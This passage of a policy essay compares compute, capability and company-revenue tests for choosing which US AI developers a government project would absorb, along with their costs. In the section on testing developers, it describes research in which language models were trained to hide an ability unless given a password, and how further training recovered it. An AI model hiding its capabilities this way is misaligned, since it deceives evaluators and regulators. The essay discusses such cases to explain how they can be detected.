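| Share of profits lost above a $10 billion limit | Largest bank that would shrink to the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.41% | $11 billion |
| 10% | $17 billion |
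| 20% | $23 billion |
| 50% | $54 billion |

Senator Sanders's bill would take half of each company's stock, so the last row is closest to it. If AI companies behaved like these banks, a company that would otherwise have AI receipts of just over $1 billion would hold them down to the bill's $200 million limit. AI companies probably wouldn't go that far, because they would be giving up much faster growth than a bank expects, and a 50 per cent loss is far outside the range of the bank data. Still, the response to a takeover would probably be much larger than anything economists have seen among banks or French manufacturers.

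New York Community Bancorp kept its assets at about $49 billion for several years while it waited for the right opportunity to pass $50 billion, according to Bank Director's *Blowing the Lid off of M&A*. Some banks cross a threshold in one jump. Bank Director gives the example of Chemical Financial, a Michigan bank that passed $10 billion in 2016 by buying a bank with $6.5 billion in assets. A developer could stay just under a limit while it gathered money and chips, then go far beyond it in a few months, so officials would need to watch developers well below the limit.

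### Counting compute across stages and partners

A compute test gives developers a reason to train just below the threshold. This isn't a problem if the government only wants training runs above 10^26 FLOP inside its project. But if models trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP are dangerous too, the threshold is too high, and officials would find this out sooner if developers had to report runs from a much lower level. A cluster of reports just under 10^26 would show that the threshold was affecting developers' decisions, as the cluster of banks at $10 billion did for banks.

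Developers could also stay below a computation threshold by dividing the work between stages of training or between companies. For example, if three companies each contributed 4 × 10^25 FLOP to one model, each would be below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, even though the model took 1.2 × 10^26. To prevent this, the law would have to count all the computation that goes into a model, whoever performs it.

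The government would then have to decide which of the three to absorb. Absorbing every contributor would be simple but would discourage ordinary collaboration. A university that had lent a few researchers and some chips to a project like Evo 2 could be included in the consolidation if the project grew large enough. A better rule would cover only the partners that direct the training or keep a full copy of the weights. Officials would need to read the partners' contracts to find out which ones do, so they could no longer apply the test by arithmetic alone.

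The EU has a workable rule for the similar case of a company that builds on someone else's published model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally counts as the developer of a new one if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than a hobbyist would use to adjust the model. If a company exceeded it, Meta's 3.8 × 10^25 could be added to the company's own total, bringing it to at least 5.1 × 10^25.

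### Reports from cloud companies

Cloud companies know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, and they can report this without seeing the customer's code or data. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at the utilisation assumed earlier. If providers had to report only customers that used more than 7 million hours, a developer could avoid being reported by splitting the run between two providers. If the threshold were 700,000 hours a year, the developer would need at least ten providers to hide the same run.

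Renting at the lower figure costs about $1.4 million a year at $2 an hour, so the reports would include many drug companies, banks and film studios that have never trained a language model. Officials would need staff to sort through the reports, and customers might object to the government knowing how much computing they buy. Providers would also have to find out who ultimately controls each customer, since a developer could rent through several companies.

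Similar duties have been proposed before. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. A California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September would have required the operators of large clusters to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a very large model.

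Officials would learn little from either approach about developers that own their chips, such as Google, Meta and xAI. The government would need chipmakers' sales records and inspectors at the data centres. That would be manageable, because there are only a handful of these companies and they are already well known.

### Testing developers that hold back

Under a capability test, a developer could stay outside by not building a dangerous ability, or by building it and hiding it. The government usually wants the first. To detect the second, officials need evidence other than what the developer prepared for the test.

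The most direct way to find a hidden ability is to give government testers the weights and let them train the model further. In 2024 a team that included researchers from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good answers often brought the ability back. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which ability to look for. A government team would have to guess, and it would need people skilled enough to write the training examples. It would also hold copies of the weights, which spies could try to steal.

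Officials could also compare a model's score with the compute used to make it, and ask for an explanation if the score was unusually low. This takes little work once they have the cloud records, but it would wrongly flag some developers. It would have flagged the Swiss universities that made Apertus, for example, because the model is weak for the compute it took. An unusually low score should therefore lead to a closer examination, but should never be enough by itself to justify a takeover.

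If officials test a model only when it is released, a developer can prepare a weak version for the test and keep a stronger one in-house. If they can arrive at any time and test whatever the staff are using that day, the developer would have to give its own researchers a worse model all year to hide the stronger one. jhallard points out that being even a few weeks behind on coding tools can matter at the frontier, so this would put the developer at a disadvantage. Fines for false statements, and legal protection for employees who report them, would make hiding a model riskier.

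### Spin-offs, quiet years and new companies

A company test can miss a developer that moves its laboratory into a separate firm, delays its sales, or closes and starts again. Senator Sanders's bill, S. 4825 in the U.S. Senate, counts companies under common majority ownership as one. It also includes several rules borrowed from tax law to address these gaps.

- **Short years.** If a company exists for only part of a year, the tax rules scale up its receipts. One that opened in July and took $110 million in AI receipts by December would count as having $220 million, which is above the limit.
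- **Predecessors.** The rules count the receipts of a company's predecessor as its own, so closing one firm and moving the business to another would not reset the total.
- **Choice of year.** A company may measure its receipts over its own tax year instead of the calendar year, but it can't switch back without the Treasury's consent. This stops it from choosing whichever period gives the lower figure each time.

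These rules cover only past sales, so they miss a developer that gives its model away or postpones charging for it. A law that counted hypothetical sales would be very hard to apply. A measure of spending or outside funding would work better for such a developer.

Requiring common majority ownership also leaves out some closely tied companies. A lab and its largest investor count separately if the investor owns 40 per cent, even if it supplies all the lab's chips. Lowering the ownership figure to 25 per cent would combine them, but it would also have made Microsoft and OpenAI one company in October 2025, when Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI. The solution is to use the combined total only to decide whether a threshold has been crossed, and to decide separately which of the companies to absorb. Microsoft's revenue could then bring OpenAI within the test without the project taking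 over Windows.

### Dates, and power to add companies later

French employers and American banks knew the limits in advance and had time to adjust. A consolidation law can reduce that time by using a reference date before the announcement. A developer that met the test on that date would be covered, whatever it did afterwards. Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June 2026, according to the U.S. Senate record, but the first year it counts began on 1 January, so companies had already made nearly half of that year's sales before they could read the bill.

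An early reference date applies a rule to people who could not have known about it, which courts and the public may find unfair. The list of developers it produces also becomes outdated while Congress debates the law, and in AI that can happen quickly, as it would have with a list that named Inflection. The government could cover any developer that met the test on either the reference date or the day of the takeover. That would include new arrivals, but the government would also take over a developer that had genuinely given up frontier work between the two dates.

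The government would still need the power to add companies after the takeover, because founders could leave and start new ones. S. 4825 automatically covers any company that later meets its definition. That rule would be too slow for a consolidation, since a new laboratory might take years to reach $200 million in receipts. A better trigger would be an application to train above the compute threshold, because a laboratory has to train a model before it can compete.

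Power to add companies later also affects companies far below the threshold for takeover. In Alvero and colleagues' simulation of the banking industry, the Dodd-Frank rules reduced the number of small banks that opened, because any new bank might one day grow large enough to face them. Investors in an AI start-up would likewise consider that it might grow large enough to be taken over. The United States would probably have fewer AI start-ups of every kind, including ones it had no reason to absorb, though a government trying to end a race might not mind. An expiry date on the power would limit the effect, as would a promise to offer a licence before considering a takeover.

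Phillip Magness, an economist at the Independent Institute, told The Center Square that Sanders's tax could push AI companies offshore. S. 4825 has a rule for companies that re-incorporate abroad. If a foreign company acquires substantially all the property of a covered AI company, the tax code would still treat it as American if the former shareholders held more than 50 per cent of its stock afterwards, compared with 80 per cent under existing law. The foreign company would also count as American if its executives ran the group mainly from the United States and at least 25 per cent of the group's staff, pay, assets or income was there. A lab that re-incorporated in Ireland but stayed in San Francisco would therefore still be treated as American. There is an exception for groups with substantial business in their new home country. The rule also covers only companies that already meet the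 bill's definition, so a lab with no sales could leave before it qualified. The bill sets no date from which a move counts, and the rule would take effect 90 days after the bill became law, so a company that left before then could argue that it had escaped. Britain's 1949 clause on steel transfers avoided that argument by applying from the day the government published the bill.

### Why staff are the hardest part

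A government can make a company hand over its shares, weights and chips, but it cannot make researchers keep working for it. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, and researchers who leave take their skills with them.

Much of that skill isn't written down. According to jhallard, a lab can use seized chips at once, but it may struggle with another lab's algorithms if they were designed for a different kind of model, and nobody can seize what the other lab's staff know from experience. Frontier labs have no reliable method for making a good model. Sometimes experiments succeed for reasons nobody can explain, and sometimes promising training runs disappoint. People who have seen many of both make better guesses about what to try next.

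When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Altman was chief executive again within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not have kept the company going without its staff.

The government could pay people to stay. When it bought a lab, it could spread the payment for employees' shares over four years, pay only those still working there, and add bonuses. Using invented figures, bonuses of $5 million a year each for 500 researchers would cost $10 billion over four years, or about 1 per cent of Anthropic's June valuation. This is cheap, but it would work least well on the senior researchers the project most needed, because many are already rich and chose their employer partly for its mission.

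Congress could instead bar researchers from working for a competitor for a period after they leave. Google DeepMind has reportedly held some of its British staff to such agreements for up to a year on full pay. A federal law would have to override California's ban on such agreements, and it would give researchers a strong reason to resign before it passed. Researchers who moved abroad could ignore it. It would also punish individuals for the government's decision to buy their employer.

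A milder rule would apply to the new employer. Researchers who leave can't train a frontier model without a great many chips, so a start-up they founded would need permission for a large training run and would appear in the cloud companies' reports. The rule would not stop them from taking what they know to a foreign lab or publishing it.

The project could lose more staff to its security rules than to any disagreement over its purpose. If everyone on the project needed a clearance, most foreign researchers would have to leave. The government might try to use their visas to keep them in approved jobs, but jhallard thinks that threatening researchers' right to work could do more damage than seizing the chips.

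### What a laboratory taken by force is worth

jhallard's imagined confrontation with Anthropic ends with the government in control of a lab that has fallen behind. The decline starts before anyone resigns. Employees stop working late, communicate more formally and spend time on records that protect them from blame, so a model that the government has ordered takes twice as long as usual. Then a few senior people leave and others have to learn their jobs. Investors become nervous while the lab still owes enormous sums for computing power, and the government has to guarantee its debts. In return it demands reports, oversight and classified work, which slow the lab further.

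The sequence is invented, but the best evidence for it, from OpenAI and Inflection, supports the claim that a lab can lose its staff very quickly. In both cases, though, Microsoft was ready to hire them. If the government absorbed every American frontier developer at once, researchers who left would have to choose between smaller companies, universities and foreign labs, and more of them might stay. If it took over Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google, their researchers would have an obvious place to go. Leaving out one strong developer could therefore make the others worth less.

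The value of taking over a lab that then stops improving also depends on what the government wants. Such a lab is of little use for military access or profits, because its best model soon falls behind those of its competitors. jhallard expects a model obtained under pressure to lose its place at the frontier within three months. If the aim was to protect weights from theft, the government would achieve most of it on the first day. If the aim was to end a race, a stalled lab might even help, as long as its former staff didn't rebuild it somewhere else.

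Buying a lab with its staff's agreement should preserve much more of its value than seizing it. The government therefore has reason to negotiate first, as Aschenbrenner expects it to, and to compel only developers that refuse. But a lab that knows the government is afraid of losing its researchers can ask a very high price.

jhallard also gives the strongest argument against his own case. Every frontier lab is trying to automate its research, and a lab that depended on 15 executives instead of 200 irreplaceable researchers would be far easier for a government to manage. METR's estimate that AI was nearly doubling the speed of AI research inside Anthropic suggests that this is under way, although nobody knows whether AI can replace the most senior researchers. On this view a government could wait until the staff mattered less and then take over with little loss. For a government worried about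 safety, that would mean leaving private labs alone until they had automated AI research, the very ability that Forethought's draft treaty would reserve for the project.

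## The three lines applied to the same developers, and what each costs

A takeover that drives away a lab's researchers does harm, and nothing offsets that harm if the lab didn't need to be taken over. Applying one fixed version of each kind of test to the same developers helps show how often each kind would pick the wrong ones.

The compute test below covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The capability test covers any developer whose best model was within ten points of the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 1 September 2026. Ten points is about eight and a half months of progress. The company test covers any developer of AI models whose organisation, counting affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in 2025. "Unknown" means an outsider can't tell from public evidence.

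### Fifteen developers, three tests

| Developer | Over 10^26 FLOP | Within ten points | Over $500 million | Needed to end the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unknown | In | In | Yes |
| Anthropic | Unknown | In | In | Yes |
| Google | Unknown | In | In | Yes |
| xAI | In | In | In | Yes |
| Meta | Unknown | In | In | Yes |
| Microsoft | Out | Unknown | In | No |
| Amazon | Unknown | Unknown | In | No |
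| Nvidia | Unknown | Out | In | No |
| Tesla | Unknown | Out | In | No |
| Thinking Machines | Unknown | Out | Out | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Unknown | Out | No |
| Physical Intelligence | Out | Out | Out | No |
| Biohub | Out | Out | Out | No |
| Ai2 | Out | Out | Out | No |
| Stanford | Out | Out | In | No |

The last column is a judgement. It assumes that a race ends only when the project includes every developer whose progress pushes the others to move faster, and that in late 2026 those developers are the five at the top.

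On public evidence, xAI is the only developer clearly above 10^26. Epoch AI puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26, with its highest confidence grade. Its figure for Claude Opus 4 rests on a guess that training took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so Anthropic could be on either side of the threshold. For OpenAI, Epoch AI has a speculative 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5 and no figure for the models that followed in 2026. Microsoft is excluded because MAI-Base-2 took about half the threshold, but a long post-training run could push it over. A government with the power to demand records could settle the nine unknowns within weeks, but a developer disputing the list still couldn't check its competitors' entries.

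The capability test gives a cleaner answer, partly by luck. The leader scored 162.5, so the line falls ten points lower, at 152.5. No American developer's best score lies between Meta's 155.2 and Thinking Machines' 150.2, so any line from about 7.5 to 12 points behind the leader would produce the same list. The starting point matters more than the size of the gap. A line ten points below Epoch AI's trend in the best score would have left Meta out by less than a tenth of a point. Microsoft and Amazon have only 2024 scores, and Safe Superintelligence has released nothing to score. Stanford's Marin 32B isn't on the index, but it does about as well on standard tests as Google's Gemma 3 27B, which is nearly 32 points behind the leader.

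The company test has no unknowns. It is also the only one of the three that includes Stanford, which earns billions of dollars a year from tuition, patients and its endowment but has far too few chips to compete.

A different index could also change the capability list. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a rival to Epoch AI's. Its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that the number of labs with a model above 50 rose from two in early June to six in mid-July. In September the company replaced some of the tests in the index. Claude Opus 5, which had scored 61 in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) in August, now scored 51, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had models above 50. A law with its line at 50 would have dropped several companies because a private firm had updated its benchmarks.

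### Counting the mistakes

The next table counts the developers that each line would miss and those it would absorb needlessly, for two purposes. To end the race, the project needs the five developers marked "Yes". To share profits, it needs nine, because Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Tesla also earn large sums from AI or from the chips, data centres and cars that depend on it. Each purpose has two columns because officials would have to decide what to do with a developer they couldn't classify.

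| Test | Race, unknowns left out | Race, unknowns taken in | Profits, unknowns left out | Profits, unknowns taken in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4 missed, 0 needless | 0 missed, 5 needless | 8 missed, 0 needless | 1 missed, 2 needless |
| Capability | 0 missed, 0 needless | 0 missed, 3 needless | 4 missed, 0 needless | 2 missed, 1 needless |
| Company | 0 missed, 5 needless | 0 missed, 5 needless | 0 missed, 1 needless | 0 missed, 1 needless |

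The company test makes the most certain mistakes when the aim is to end the race, but only one when the aim is to share profits. That mistake is Stanford, and exempting universities would fix it.

The capability test's perfect result for the race is somewhat suspect, because the judgement about which developers the project needs depends largely on who is near the frontier, which the index also measures. Somebody who thinks Microsoft already pushes the others to hurry would count it as a sixth needed developer. The capability test would then miss one developer if officials left the unknowns out, the compute test would miss five, and the company test would lead to four needless absorptions instead of five.

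Whether to take in the unknowns depends on whether missing frontier labs would cost more than absorbing other developers needlessly. In the earlier invented example, leaving out a frontier lab caused a net loss of $200 billion, and absorbing a general-purpose developer a year behind caused a net loss of $50 billion. At those values, leaving out the compute test's unknowns would cost $800 billion for four missed labs, and taking them all in would cost $250 billion for five needless absorptions, so officials should take in every unknown. The answer reverses if the average needless absorption costs more than $160 billion, and the five include Amazon and Nvidia.

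### What a needless absorption costs

Training a frontier model earns no revenue itself. Companies recover the expense by running the model for customers or by using it to improve something else they sell. A project meant to end a race would therefore have no use for the revenue it took over, but it would have to look after the customers.

For the mixed companies, the surplus is very large. At their latest rates, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia together sell about $1.5 trillion of goods and services a year, and probably very little of that comes from models they trained themselves. If the government absorbed all three needlessly, it would become responsible for sales more than twenty times Anthropic's.

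Anthropic's share-sale filings are the best public record of who depends on an AI developer. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). About 250 spent at least $10 million. The filing also gives net revenue retention of roughly 900 per cent, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that over half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were among the customers that spent at least $100,000.

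Those customers could switch to another model, and many already use several. But if the government had absorbed every developer near the frontier, the customers would have to choose between the project, a much weaker American model and a Chinese one. The number of large customers grew more than twelvefold in a year, so a disruption that was tolerable in 2025 would be much worse in 2027.

Taking over a cloud company would affect a wider group. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together used probably less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 per cent of it at the time. Even if the five labs had used only chips belonging to those five owners, at least 21 per cent of the world total, or three-tenths of the owners'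 chips, would have been used for something else. Some of that other use is the owners' own work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that Google rents a large portion of its chips to other firms or assigns them to other internal uses, so Google DeepMind can't use them. Seizing all of Google's chips to stop its lab would affect everyone else who uses them.

Investors would want a fair price, but what counts as fair can change within weeks. When Anthropic first published its prospectus, some investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. On 10 November it offered shares at $70 to $78, which implied a value of about $1.02 trillion at the top of the range, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). If a law had fixed compensation at the value on a particular date, the choice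 of date could have shifted close to a trillion dollars between taxpayers and shareholders. Talk of a takeover would also move the price.

A buyer would also take on Anthropic's commitments to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. The company's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion. Private owners can expect growth to cover the difference. If customers left after a takeover, the Treasury would have to cover the shortfall or break contracts with the cloud companies building the data centres.

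The harm from lost competition is the hardest to quantify. In mid-July the three highest-scoring models on Artificial Analysis's index came from three different labs and were within three points of one another. Such close competition keeps prices down and lets customers switch when a model gets worse. A project meant to end a race is meant to end that competition, at least among the developers it needs. But absorbing a developer that wasn't racing would remove a supplier without making anyone safer.

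### The critics' case and the reply

*An End to AI Competition?*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, criticises Senator Sanders's bill partly because its $200 million line reaches well past the leading companies. The think tank expects government shareholding to replace competition on merit with political favour, so that suppliers would care more about their relationship with the White House than about having the best product. It also warns that an AI company could use the government's seat on its board to lobby for rules that keep newcomers out. The bill would require the government's directors to pursue public goals even against the company's financial interests, and would protect them from lawsuits for doing so. American Action Forum worries that other directors would change their votes out of fear of retribution.

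American Action Forum's strongest point concerns directors who serve the same owner in every company. The Clayton Act of 1914 generally forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competitors. The bill tells the government's representatives not to coordinate the companies, but they would all have the same instructions, and the group doesn't see how anyone could enforce the ban. Its worry about coordination is a good one, but it goes too far in calling common ownership itself generally illegal, since large investment funds often hold shares in competing companies.

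Much of this criticism is weak against a consolidation of only the five developers at the top of the table, because its supporters want coordination and would say so. But the criticism applies fully to every other developer. If the government owned Nvidia, a robot maker or a hospital that needed chips would have to stay on good terms with officials, and the public would get nothing in return. The critics' case therefore supports a narrow boundary at least as well as it supports no consolidation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who rejects all the usual grounds for central control, would not accept even the narrow boundary.

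Schneier and Sanders, who favour public ownership, describe the competition as largely wasteful, so on their view there is little to lose by ending it. They say the best models are nearly interchangeable, and that companies keep training rival versions at ever larger scale to impress investors. They argue that a public laboratory could decide how much training was worth its cost, publish its methods, and refuse advertisers' money. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, and Congress oversees about $200 billion a year of research.

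The complaint about duplication has some merit, since five labs probably do run many of the same experiments. But interchangeable models and falling prices mainly hurt investors, and to customers they look like competition working. The essay also relies on the companies failing, and by November Anthropic wasn't close to failing. Its revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year, and its operating loss was 3 per cent of revenue. Most of its $104 billion net loss over nine months was an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value.

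Ackerman argues for public ownership on the grounds that AI is a weapon of mass destruction. This argument doesn't depend on the market, so it is a better reason for taking over a profitable company. But it justifies taking over only developers that have such a weapon, which excludes most of those in the table.

### A combined rule in four steps

Officials can apply a compute test to every developer and learn more about a few of them from a capability test, but they can find out what to take only by examining the company itself. A combined rule would use the tests in that order and let the developer appeal before officials did anything irreversible.

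The compute filter would come first, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP that includes post-training. That threshold alone would miss some strong models. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the line. V4 Pro scores 149.7 on Epoch's index, above Grok 4's 147.1, though Grok 4 took perhaps fifty times as much computation. Training methods also keep getting more efficient. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta claims that its new methods can match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. The filter therefore needs two more triggers, one for heavy use of rented or owned chips and one for raising more than $500 million from investors.

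If the estimate for MAI-Base-2 is right, seven of the fifteen developers have a known model above 10^25: the top five plus Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon, Tesla, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence would have to hand over records. Physical Intelligence has raised more than $1 billion, so officials would ask about its plans but probably do nothing more. Officials would not contact Biohub, Ai2 or Stanford. Every developer under examination would keep serving customers, but it could not move weights, sell chips or transfer its research staff to another company.

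In the capability review, government testers would test each developer's strongest model, released or not, with access to its weights. They would probably confirm the five and rule out Nvidia, Tesla and Thinking Machines. Microsoft and Amazon, whose scores on Epoch AI's index date from 2024, would get new scores, and Safe Superintelligence would get its first. The testers should base any line on a fixed set of tests, so that an update like Artificial Analysis's couldn't change the list partway through the review.

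For each developer within ten points of the leader, officials would then decide whether a licence was enough and, if not, whether they needed the whole company, its laboratory or just its chips. They would have to read the company's governing documents closely. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company the seven founders own, that will carry 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. A separate trust elects most of the directors. The share and the trust's stock have no claim on profits, so their fair price might be close to nothing. A government that bought every ordinary share on the stock exchange would still have under half the votes and could not choose most of the board, so a takeover law would have to cancel those rights explicitly.

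The developer could appeal on the grounds that officials got the facts wrong, that a lighter measure would have worked, or that the price was too low. Only the first two kinds of appeal need to delay the transfer. American law already lets the government take land immediately and settle the price afterwards, and it could treat shares the same way.

Speed matters because the line moves as the best score rises. Suppose officials had two weeks to collect records, 60 days to test, 30 to decide and another 60 for the appeal. In those five and a half months, the best score on Epoch AI's index would normally rise by about six points. A developer that started eight points behind could end up well outside the line or in the lead, so the testers would need to repeat their measurements just before the decision.

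### Who would decide, and who would hear the appeal

The managers of the government project should not choose which competitors to absorb, because they would want to bring in both the strongest rivals and any awkward critics. Separating the roles requires one body that tests, one that decides, and a court.

The testers could be based in the Commerce Department, where Anthropic's proposal for regulating AI puts them, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which draws on reporting by Politico. Under the proposal, independent evaluators would judge whether a model posed an imminent risk of causing $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Truthout points out that the labs might pay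 the evaluators' salaries. That would be unacceptable for a takeover, and Congress should fund the testers itself.

Sanders's bill offers a possible model for making the decision, a seven-member commission appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. That is better than leaving the choice to one official, and much better than leaving it to the Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority. But the commission's goals would include worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and with so many goals it could justify taking over almost any developer. A commission that decides which developers to take over needs one stated purpose. It should also have to publish its reasons, with the classified parts going to the court and the relevant committees of Congress.

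Anthropic's draft would also let only the federal district court in Washington halt a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request. A single court would make sense for takeovers too, since its judges would gain experience and could handle secret evidence. A takeover law should also copy the draft's requirement that the government persuade a judge before it acts, because a dispersed laboratory is harder to restore than a halted model.

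Sixty days is short for a lawsuit, but possible. When President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. That case was about whether the president had the power to seize them. A dispute over test scores and training records would need expert witnesses, and a judge might reasonably ask for more time. If the litigation took two years, the frontier would have moved about 28 points, and a developer that had been frozen throughout would win back a company of little value.

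### Reviewing the line, leaving it and crossing it

A ten-point band covers less than nine months of progress, so a yearly review would be too slow. A review every six months would keep the line within about seven points of where it should be, and the commission could call an extra one after a sudden jump like Meta's in April. Congress would set the purpose and the general method, and the commission would set the numbers, because they would always be out of date if every change had to go through Congress.

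The filter would need adjusting as well. Even a line at 10^26 FLOP could cover hundreds of models by 2030, and Epoch AI thinks its projections probably undercount the smaller ones. A filter at 10^25 would cover far more. The commission could keep the work manageable by excusing any developer whose best model was, say, 20 points behind and whose chip use was not growing quickly. The growth condition matters because a small developer can expand fast. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on computing has been rising about fourfold a year. At that pace, a developer that now spends a sixteenth as much as Anthropic would reach Anthropic's present spending in two years.

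A developer should need more than a low score to leave the process. The best score rises even if that developer trains nothing, so a company near the line could escape by waiting. From its position on 1 September, Meta would have fallen outside a ten-point line after a little over two months without a better model, and xAI after a little over three. Either could easily hold back a finished model for that long. To leave, a developer should have to accept a binding limit on its training runs, with inspections, and stay outside the line for two reviews in a row.

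Leaving is much harder after a takeover. Britain sold its steel companies back to private owners, but it took about fourteen years and one company never found a buyer. An AI laboratory would lose most of its value in a fraction of that time. The most practical exit would be to sell the parts the project doesn't need. The law could require the commission to justify keeping each business within a year of a takeover, and to sell any it couldn't justify. An absorbed Anthropic might then get back its products and customers while the project kept its training teams. The law could also expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it, which would at least force Congress to consider whether there was still a reason for the project to be the only one.

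Newcomers would need permission before starting any training run above the filter. Officials would know about these developers before they had a dangerous model, and a newcomer that didn't want the government's attention could keep its runs below the filter. If a newcomer still came within ten points of the leader, the default should be a licence that caps its further training. It would be absorbed only if it broke the cap or agreed to sell.

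That default matters most if the government project slows down. Suppose the project paused at a score of 170 to fix a safety problem, and an outsider at 155 kept improving at the usual 14 points a year. The outsider would cross the line at 160 in a little over four months without changing its behaviour. Automatic absorption would then require the project to take in a new company, with its staff and unfinished models, during the pause. Under a licence, the commission could instead tell the outsider to stop at 160.
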